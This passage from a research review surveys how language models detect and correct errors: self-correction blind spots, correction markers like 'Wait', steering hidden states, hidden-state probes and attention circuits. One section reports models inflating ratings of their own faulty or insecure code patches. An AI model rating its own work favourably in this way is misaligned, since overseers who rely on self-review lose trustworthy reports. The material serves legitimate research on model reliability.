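Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. If a model's accuracy is 80% when the error is the user's and 20% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The table shows average accuracy for the 14 models on the three datasets.

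| Dataset | Errors | User's error | Model's error | Model's error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 trivial questions, each with a wrong answer | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, into which GPT-4.1 put a mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 solutions to harder problems, with genuine mistakes by a language model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

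The average blind spot was 64.5%, but models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Tsui tested separately, corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's turn on these questions and 42.7% of those in its own. Because the measure is a ratio, a model can also have a large blind spot when it corrects few errors in either version. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89% on the hardest dataset, where it corrected 18.1% of the errors in the user's turn and 2.0% of those in its own.

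Lack of knowledge cannot explain why a model leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected, but the result does not show that the model failed to detect the error. "The answer is 3." is a complete answer, so the turn will most likely end there, as it does in Tsui's example. In the user version, the model has to write a reply. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. The user version is also easier to pass, because a model can solve the problem and ignore what the user wrote.

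### Correction markers and the data behind them

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. As in the OLMo-2 tests, every case starts from an error, so a model that objected to everything would also do better. Almost half of the trivial questions are about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so switching to the other number always gives the right answer. The gains on mathematics are better evidence, because a model that objects still has to find the correct number.

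Tsui suspected that the models had been trained on few examples of self-correction. He counted how often seven correction markers, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", appeared in public datasets that developers use to fine-tune chat models. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none, and the 95th percentile was one. In two collections of reasoning traces, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of that difference must come from length, since reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. "But" and "However" also often have nothing to do with a mistake.

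Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, the model corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Its accuracy on errors in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the measured blind spot, but most of the change comes from the model correcting more errors in its own turn.

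More than 98% of these traces were not about mathematics, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model which mathematical mistakes people flag. Yet the model corrected many more of those mistakes. More likely, the traces taught it a general habit of reviewing answers, and it then used mathematics it already knew. This fits the learned-checking account, in which models learn the habit of checking from correction data and learn what counts as correct from ordinary text.

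Tsui used low-rank fine-tuning, which had barely helped in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. The results may differ because Ye's models had to learn a new way of continuing after a mistake, while Llama could already solve most of these problems when the error came from a user.

### Steering along the conversational role

Tsui also used the two versions to look for the effect of the speaker inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded the hidden state at the last token of each error, then subtracted the average state for errors in the user's turn from the average for errors in the model's turn. He called the result the conversational-role direction. He then subtracted multiples of this vector at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn, which should make the state more like the one for a user's error.

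| Model and dataset | No steering | Strength 3 | Strength 5 | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics | 1.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 27.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama, harder mathematics | 2.0% | 13.4% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 19.0% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
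| Qwen, harder mathematics | 14.1% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |

Tsui computed the direction using only the school mathematics problems, so the gains on the other datasets show that it is not specific to those problems. At strength 3, the direction did significantly better than a random vector of the same length in every case except Qwen on the trivial questions, where there was little room to improve. At strength 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as if the preceding text had come from a user.

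This is good evidence that how these two models represent the speaker affects whether they correct an error. It is weaker evidence about detection, because Tsui did not steer the models on correct answers.

"Wait" seems to work differently. It greatly improved correction in both models but shifted their hidden states along this direction by the equivalent of a strength of only 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Tsui suggests that it works because models learned in pretraining to associate such words with reconsidering.

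### Flagging an error or silently avoiding it

In a later experiment, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) remove one weakness of this design by asking the model to check its work in every condition. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model then failed to correct it. Next they told the model to audit its reasoning. In one condition they gave it no further help. In the others they first repeated the claim in a message from the user, a calculator tool or a stored memory. A reply counted as a correction only if it identified the claim as wrong.

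Attributing the claim to an outside source raised the correction rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the size of any one effect is uncertain. In the other two combinations, the models already corrected most errors when asked to audit.

Repeating a claim also tells the model where to look. To separate that from the effect of the source, the researchers tried several ways of repeating it to Qwen2.5-72B:

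| How the wrong claim appeared | Share of replies that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated inside neutral tags | 40.0% |
| Repeated as a stored memory | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart therefore accounts for 23 of the 53 points, and presenting it as a memory accounts for the other 30. Repeating it in the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

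The rate of correct final answers changed much less, and not significantly. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned that they can reject part of their own reasoning.

That interpretation fits the checking explanation, in which the source affects what the model reports more than what it computes. But a model can recompute an answer without having detected an error, and a probe of the last layer did no better than a baseline at predicting which claims a model would correct. The silent recovery was also unreliable. In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, the model adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when it came from the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source.

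### What happens with natural errors

In the tests described so far, the models had not made the errors themselves, even when the errors appeared in the model's turn. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in their normal output, then showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

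This result deserves more weight than the 64.5% figure, which describes errors that the experimenters chose. The models could correct most of those errors when they appeared in the user's turn, but moving natural errors there led to the correction of at most about one in nine. The blind-spot formula is uninformative for natural errors because they were selected so that accuracy in the model's turn is zero. Any model that corrected even one of them in the user's turn would have a blind spot of 100%.

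For the remaining errors, roughly nine in ten, the test cannot distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 398 and accepts the same equation from a user. It may be unable to work out that the product is 408, or it may be able to but not have tried. A researcher can rule out the first explanation for "1 + 1 = 3" by asking the model what 1 + 1 is. But when the error is natural, the model has already answered the question wrongly, so another wrong answer would not show which explanation is correct.

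Problem difficulty explains some of the failures. For errors from one of the two sources, removing the olympiad-level problems raised the share corrected from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%. The scoring also undercounts detection, because a model that rejected the error but could not find the right answer counted as failing. Some of the successes, however, may have been lucky second attempts. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had enough knowledge to catch.

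### Models rating their own code

Researchers need a model's verdicts on its right answers as well as its wrong ones to learn how the speaker affects detection. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) collected both for code. They had models write patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems and ran each project's tests to see which worked. The models rated how likely their patches were to be correct, in one of three settings: the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, it appeared in the model's previous turn, or the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single response.

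When the models rated patches in a new conversation, their ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when the rating was in the same response as the patch. At 0.89, the faulty patch gets the better rating in about 11% of pairs of one working and one faulty patch, compared with about 1% in a new conversation. The models mostly raised their ratings of faulty patches, which makes errors harder to pick out than a general increase in ratings would.

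When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, while GPT-5's ratings of those patches got worse. The format of the request therefore does not explain the drop, and tests that use a fixed set of other people's code would miss most of the problem. Across ten models, ratings were generally most inflated when a model rated its own patch.

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. For insecure patches shown in a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. But in one setting with insecure patches, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work.

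The text's position in the conversation seems to determine the effect, which agrees with Tsui's steering results. If models simply followed what people flag in different authors' writing, a plain statement of authorship should have had a larger effect than it did. Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing something acts as a commitment that affects the later judgement, but they did not look for a mechanism inside the models.

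The AUROC of 0.99 in the code study is compatible with small models correcting about a tenth of their own errors or fewer, because the study used much stronger models and rating a patch is easier than repairing it. The AUROC also compares patches for different problems, so it may partly reflect how well the models predicted each problem's difficulty. Despite the bias, the ratings were quite informative about which patches were faulty.

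### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Models have also missed many mistakes that they neither made nor appeared to have made. BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset published by Tyen and colleagues in 2023, contains 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2, most of them wrong. A model had to name the step with the first mistake or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.87%, although people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

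In a second experiment, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own solutions. A program went back to that step, sampled up to eight replacements, stopping at the first that differed from the original, and let the model continue. For comparison, it did the same from a random step. The table lists the repair results alongside newer results on finding mistakes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026).

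| Task | First mistake found by GPT-4 | First mistake found by o3 | Wrong answers PaLM 2 repaired, true location | Wrong answers PaLM 2 repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 91.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
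| Closing brackets in order | 17.1% | 88.7% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

(The GPT-4 figures are for a prompt that shows the whole solution at once. It reached 52.87% when it judged one step at a time.)

Knowing the error's location roughly doubled the repairs on most tasks and spoiled at most about 11% of the answers that had been right. But on every task, PaLM 2 still left more than half of its wrong answers unrepaired. The paper's title, which says that models can correct errors once they know the location, therefore overstates what the models of that time could do. The program also contributed to the repairs by rejecting the old step if the model produced it again.

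The other half of the title, that models cannot find reasoning errors, no longer holds for short problems like these. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, found the first mistake in more than 80% of the solutions on four of the five tasks. The benefit of reasoning varied by task. Two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B differed by less than a percentage point on arithmetic, but on sorting words the version trained to reason scored 50.8% and the other 2.8%.

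The layout of the reasoning also affects whether a model finds its own mistakes. Samanta and colleagues told models that their answer was wrong and had them look for the first error in the same reasoning, shown either as separate steps or as continuous text. Depending on the model, the models went back to a point before the first error in 36% to 90% of cases with separate steps, and in 17% to 67% with continuous text. They also flagged four percentage points more of their wrong answers, with no increase in false alarms, when they answered questions about their facts and calculations without seeing their original response.

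Errors in long tasks remain much harder to detect. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps taken by agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and those are easier to recognise than the step that caused them.

Results are even worse on longer agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs that averaged about 30 steps and sometimes reached 200. Of six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best found that mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs in which an agent used a computer terminal. In 38.5% of the runs that contained an error, the agent itself never noticed it.

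Software agents in these runs tended to miss their mistakes but recover anyway, because the results of running the code showed what had gone wrong. Agents at the terminal more often noticed an error but stayed stuck. Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters on the marked runs, and it located the first mistake in a run better than any of the six large models. It also worked on scientific tasks that were absent from its training, so what it learned about mistakes was not limited to one kind of work.

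## Predicting errors from hidden states

When a model accepts a wrong sum, we can't tell from its reply whether the right answer was present somewhere in its computation. Researchers can use probes to look for that answer or for a more general sign that something is wrong, though it is often unclear what such a sign represents.

### Two answers in one hidden state

The clearest results concern three-digit addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, add pairs of numbers with totals below 1,000. They read its hidden state at the equals sign. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the hundreds digit comes next. It got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and all but one of those answers had a wrong hundreds digit.

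The researchers collected 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong. They trained one probe to predict the hundreds digit that the model would write and another to predict the correct one. In the later layers, hidden states for different digits form a rough circle, so one type of probe projects the hidden state onto a plane and turns the angle of the resulting point into a digit:

*digit = 10 × angle / 360°*

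Suppose a model is adding 347 and 256. The last two digits give 47 + 56 = 103, so the model should carry the 1 and get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the hundreds digit. Instead, it loses the carry and is about to write 503 rather than 603.

1. The researchers save the model's hidden state at the equals sign, in a late layer.
2. The first probe finds an angle near 180°, which means that the model will write 5.
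3. The second probe projects the same hidden state onto a different plane and finds an angle near 216°, which gives 6.
4. The digits differ, so the detector predicts an error.

Each probe was more than 90% accurate in the late layers. Most of the error detectors that Sun and colleagues built also exceeded 90% accuracy, and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues trained the detectors on the model's own errors, which may be why the detectors did much better on such errors than the iGSM probe. The detectors use the hidden state from before the model produces its answer, so they predict errors rather than detect ones already made.

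Because the model rarely gets these sums wrong, most of the answers flagged in ordinary use would be correct. A detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag 99 of the roughly 104 errors in every 10,000 sums, along with about 495 correct answers.

The probes also worked on sums inside word problems. Sun and colleagues took school mathematics problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In one problem, Gemma added 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour and got 2,745 instead of 2,645. Probes trained only on plain sums predicted errors in these equations with about 85% accuracy. When Gemma reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best probe reached 72%. The drop suggests that the signal is partly tied to the layout of the sum.

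### What the arithmetic probes leave open

To check its answer by comparison, a model needs both the answer it is about to give and a second one to compare it with. The probes suggest that Gemma's hidden states contain enough information for this, but the researchers' program does the comparing. The experiment doesn't show that a later layer compares the two digits, and the model still writes the wrong one.

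A further experiment suggests that the model cannot easily use the information the probe detects. A detector run on 685 steps from the word problems flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo the sum, the model corrected only 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), even with the best wording.

The second probe might also have computed the correct digit itself instead of finding it in the hidden state. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers being added. These probes already reached 88% to 100% accuracy at layer 5, but the correct answer became readable only in much later layers. If the second probe had been doing the addition, it should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. The researchers conclude that the hidden state probably contains partial, noisy information about the result,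 which the probe cleans up.

Even with that control, a probe could predict errors by recognising sums where a carry is a close call. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that some models' mistakes fit a simple rule, in which the model has a fixed chance of failing wherever this happens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats an answer digit that is one too low as a lost carry, and one that is one too high as a carry the model added by mistake. A probe might therefore even find the correct digit by reading the planned one and adjusting it. Sun and colleagues balanced their sums by digit and by correctness, but not by difficulty. A stronger test would compare right and wrong answers to sums with equally close carries.

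When a model makes a mistake, its hidden states don't always contain the correct answer. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numbers and add them. When they failed, the two numbers were often still readable in the hidden states, but the correct sum was almost absent. The sum appeared among the top two decoded numbers 10 to 16 times as often when the model succeeded as when it failed. This method decodes the hidden states directly, so it could miss information that a trained probe would find. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a task with about 50 possible answers. After the model had chosen a wrong answer, a probe could still identify the right one 74% of the time. Whether the hidden states still contain the right answer seems to depend on which step of the computation failed.

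### Signals at the answer itself

Most research on predicting errors concerns factual questions, which usually require no calculation. In the influential paper *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued that hidden states contain more information about truth than a model's answers suggest. They studied four models, all versions of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, on ten datasets.

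Their first finding is that how well a probe detects errors depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" is the token that determines whether the answer is right. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or of the question. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

| Detector | Trivia | Resolving pronouns | Mathematics |
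|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer (no probe) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The scores are higher at the answer than at the end of the question, so the later hidden state contains extra information about whether the answer is right. Some of that information could be simple, such as which answers tend to be wrong.

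Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. Some of the large gains came on questions where the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the probe's choices, because each choice was among answers to the same question.

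But choosing the right answer from a list does not show that it was present when the model wrote the wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested this more directly in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by checking whether a probe could tell the first token of the correct answer from those of similar answers, such as other birthplaces. The probe succeeded in 27% to 31% of cases where the model favoured a wrong token, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. So the correct answer was readable more often than chance would explain, but this probe did not find it in most of these cases.

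Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state to give the correct token as much support as it has in typical successes. The model then chose that token in 83% to 92% of all failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38% of cases. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others, so they were not near misses either.

Orgad and colleagues also found a limit to their claim when they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat the lowest token score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is evidence against a single truth signal that works for every task. It is compatible with the checking account, since a model could check a sum and a birthplace in different ways, but it would also fit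 a set of separate cues that don't involve checking.

### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that probes can use this to predict errors because many wrong answers are guesses about unfamiliar subjects.

A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because a city name fits the sentence. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is also wrong, since he was born in Honolulu. But Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so the model is drawing on a real association, one that would give the right answer if the question were where he lived before he became president.

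Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 answers by Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. They then tested how well different detectors could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

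| What the detector uses (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The popularity baseline in the last row uses nothing from the model, yet it identifies unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. It doesn't help identify associated errors, which made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A user who asks about well-known people will therefore see more of the errors that these probes miss.

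This fits a result from Orgad and colleagues, who also trained probes to recognise different patterns of error from the hidden states. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Errors seem easier to recognise from hidden states when the model lacks an answer than when it has learned a firm but false association.

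The contrast between the two kinds of error comes partly from the method. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so a probe that detects this dependence was bound to struggle to tell the two apart. Even so, an AUROC of 0.69 could reflect a weak signal about truth. Their last-token analysis also used the end of the prompt, before the answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer, and Kumaran and colleagues found one just after it that predicted which answers Gemma would reject.

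A successful probe on trivia questions is weak evidence for either explanation of error detection. The probe may be detecting a sign that the model is not recalling anything. Such a sign can predict an error even if the model doesn't compare its answer with a rule or a second answer, and even if it has no knowledge of what people correct.

### What hidden states add to the output

A hidden state can predict errors well and still be of little use to someone who already has the model's output. In October 2026, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much it adds. They first built a strong detector from the question, the response, its length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a probe's score and measured the difference:

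*gain = AUROC with outputs and hidden states − AUROC with outputs alone*

The study tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models had to name the catalogue identifier of a security weakness or attack technique, and in the other they answered multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Outputs alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
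| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full response added to the outputs | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The paper's summary gives gains of about 0.004 on the identifier task and 0.039 on multiple choice. The first is weak evidence about hidden states, because the output detector had almost no room to improve. An answer counted as wrong if it named an identifier that was not in the catalogue, and for Qwen, a detector that used only the identifiers in the response already reached 0.98. The two gains are much more alike as shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score, with the hidden states closing 14% of that distance for Llama on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice.

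The last two rows show how much the gain depends on what the probe is compared with. Llama usually explained its choice, and giving the output detector that explanation cut the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. A study that compares a probe only with token probabilities will therefore tend to overstate what the probe adds.

The model computes its token probabilities from the last hidden state, so the information in the two is bound to overlap. A probe can therefore add little to token probabilities even when hidden states contain a lot of information about errors. However, the results show that a high AUROC for a probe is poor evidence of knowledge that the model doesn't express.

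### Shortcuts that look like knowledge of errors

A hidden state reflects the question's topic, its difficulty and much else about the text. A probe will use any of these features that separate right answers from wrong ones in its training data, so experiments need a separate control for each.

| Shortcut | How a probe can exploit it | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | It predicts an error whenever the question is hard | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
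| Topic | It predicts an error for subjects or dates on which the model does badly | Test within one topic and period, or compare answers to the same question |
| Answer length | It predicts an error when the response is long | Compare responses of similar length |
| Familiarity | It predicts an error when the model has learned little about the subject | Compare right and wrong answers that rely equally on learned associations |

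Question difficulty may be the most important factor. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used probes to predict models' errors from their hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. Counting how many of five other models failed the same question gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Those models have no access to the first model's computation, so much of what makes errors predictable must come from the questions.

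In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, whether the final answer would be right. Adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, were also included, the gain fell to 0.053 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer better 74% of the time, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well, so the model's visible text contained much the same information.

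Topic can mislead in a similar way. Many question sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, so a probe can do well by recognising recent dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) added obscure questions about earlier events, which models often get wrong even though the answers were probably in their training data. It also compared each probe with classifiers that used only the question, including its words, length and topic. For Qwen3 1.7B, the hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy on this set.

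The same comparison gave a very different result for Llama 3.2 3B, whose hidden states added 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other two model families describe no such training. If that explains the difference, training a model on its own errors can strengthen the internal signal. But the three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that.

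Length matters most for long responses. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often predicted errors as well as more elaborate methods. But length does not explain every result. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to find responses that made claims their source documents did not support. On summaries, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.770 to 0.838, while ranking by length reached only 0.515.

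Familiarity is harder to remove, because answers to the same question can differ in how familiar they are. For a question about where Obama was born, "Chicago" may be more strongly associated with him than the correct answer, "Honolulu". The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues selected come closest to a fair test, and on these the best probe reached 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

Some datasets also give away the answer in the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six datasets in *PARALLAX* and found that four included both a correct and a false answer there. On one of these, a text-similarity measure reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model. On a dataset without this flaw, the best probes still reached 0.91. On another, RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods did clearly better than chance.

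That failure probably reflects the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on 15,090 and reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark. Asking the probed models directly whether a response was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, so their hidden states were much more informative than their verdicts. But these models had not written the responses, so the probes cannot have relied on any trace of how the errors were produced. To show that a model has special access to its own mistakes, researchers would need to find that its hidden states predict those mistakes better than the hidden states of a similar model reading the same text.

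## Attention heads and features that respond to errors

A probe can find information about an error that the model never uses. Researchers who want to learn how a model reaches its verdict have to find the parts of the network that turn "valid" into "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues did this for simple sums in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. These models could do every sum, but they checked sums mostly by comparing the numbers in the text with each other. This seems to be partly because the right answer forms only in layers after the comparison.

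### Pairs of solutions that differ in one number

In each prompt, the researchers asked the model whether a piece of reasoning contained a mistake, then gave it a short word problem with a solution. The prompt ended with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word was its verdict. The researchers paired each correct solution with a copy that had one wrong number. In some pairs the error was in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), and in others it was in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). They wrote eight templates and generated 6,000 pairs from each for both kinds of error.

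A model got credit for a pair only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one. Always giving the same verdict would score 0%, and tossing a coin for each solution would score 25%. The models scored between 59% and 99%, so all of them could detect these errors at least some of the time.

### Finding the circuit

A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Bertolazzi and colleagues built theirs from edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position. Patching them one at a time would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation called edge attribution patching, which scores every edge after two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

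*estimated effect of an edge ≈ (activity with the error − activity without it) × slope of the verdict*

The slope measures how quickly the balance between "invalid" and "valid" shifts as the activity changes. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, so it can be wrong where the network's response is nonlinear.

The researchers ranked the edges by this score and added them in order until the circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's preference for the right verdict. They then kept the edges that recurred across templates. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this left 245 edges for errors in the sum and 53 for errors in the final answer. The two circuits shared 49 edges, which alone reproduced about 80% of the preference for the right verdict on either kind of error. Most of the important edges were in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, where the model first has both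 numbers available.

### Heads that compare digits

Attention in each layer is split into several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. A layer 12 head in Qwen's circuit links the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time. When the sum is given as 16 and the final answer as 13, the head attends strongly from the 1 in 13 to the 1 in 16, but not from the 3 to the 6. When both numbers are 13, it attends strongly from each digit of the answer to the matching digit of the sum.

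Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads, and they found several in every model. Other heads attend strongly when the numbers differ. All the numbers in these sums were between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and an error could appear only in the second.

A comparison like this can detect that two numbers disagree, but not which one is wrong. That would explain why the two circuits overlap so much and why each model's scores on the two kinds of error differed by at most two percentage points.

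### The same wrong number twice

If the models rely on this comparison, they should miss an error when both numbers are wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The table shows the share of pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the final answer only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
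| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Three of the four models did worse than chance on the matching errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, strongly tended to call the faulty solutions valid. Scores fell most for the model that specialises in mathematics, so its almost perfect scores on the single errors don't show that it checked the addition.

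To test whether the heads cause this, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a solution with 16 in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from a solution containing 16 and 13. The model then detected many more of the errors. A similar intervention worked in the other models, with only two heads needed in Qwen2.5-Math. However, the researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by more than three, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict when amplified, but not how much they contribute at normal strength.

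### The right sum forms too late

The circuits for completing "5 + 8 =" were mainly in higher layers than those for judging a solution. Similarly, a probe for the correct sum succeeded only in the higher layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, much as Sun and colleagues could read the correct answer only in Gemma's later layers.

This order matters because information moves through the layers in one direction. A head in layer 12 can use information from earlier tokens, but only what the layers before it have computed. If the model computes the 13 in layer 22, no head in layer 12 can use it, even at a later token.

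To test this explanation, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B's early layers the missing information by adding the layer-22 hidden state at the first digit of the written sum to the layer-1 state at the second digit. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much.

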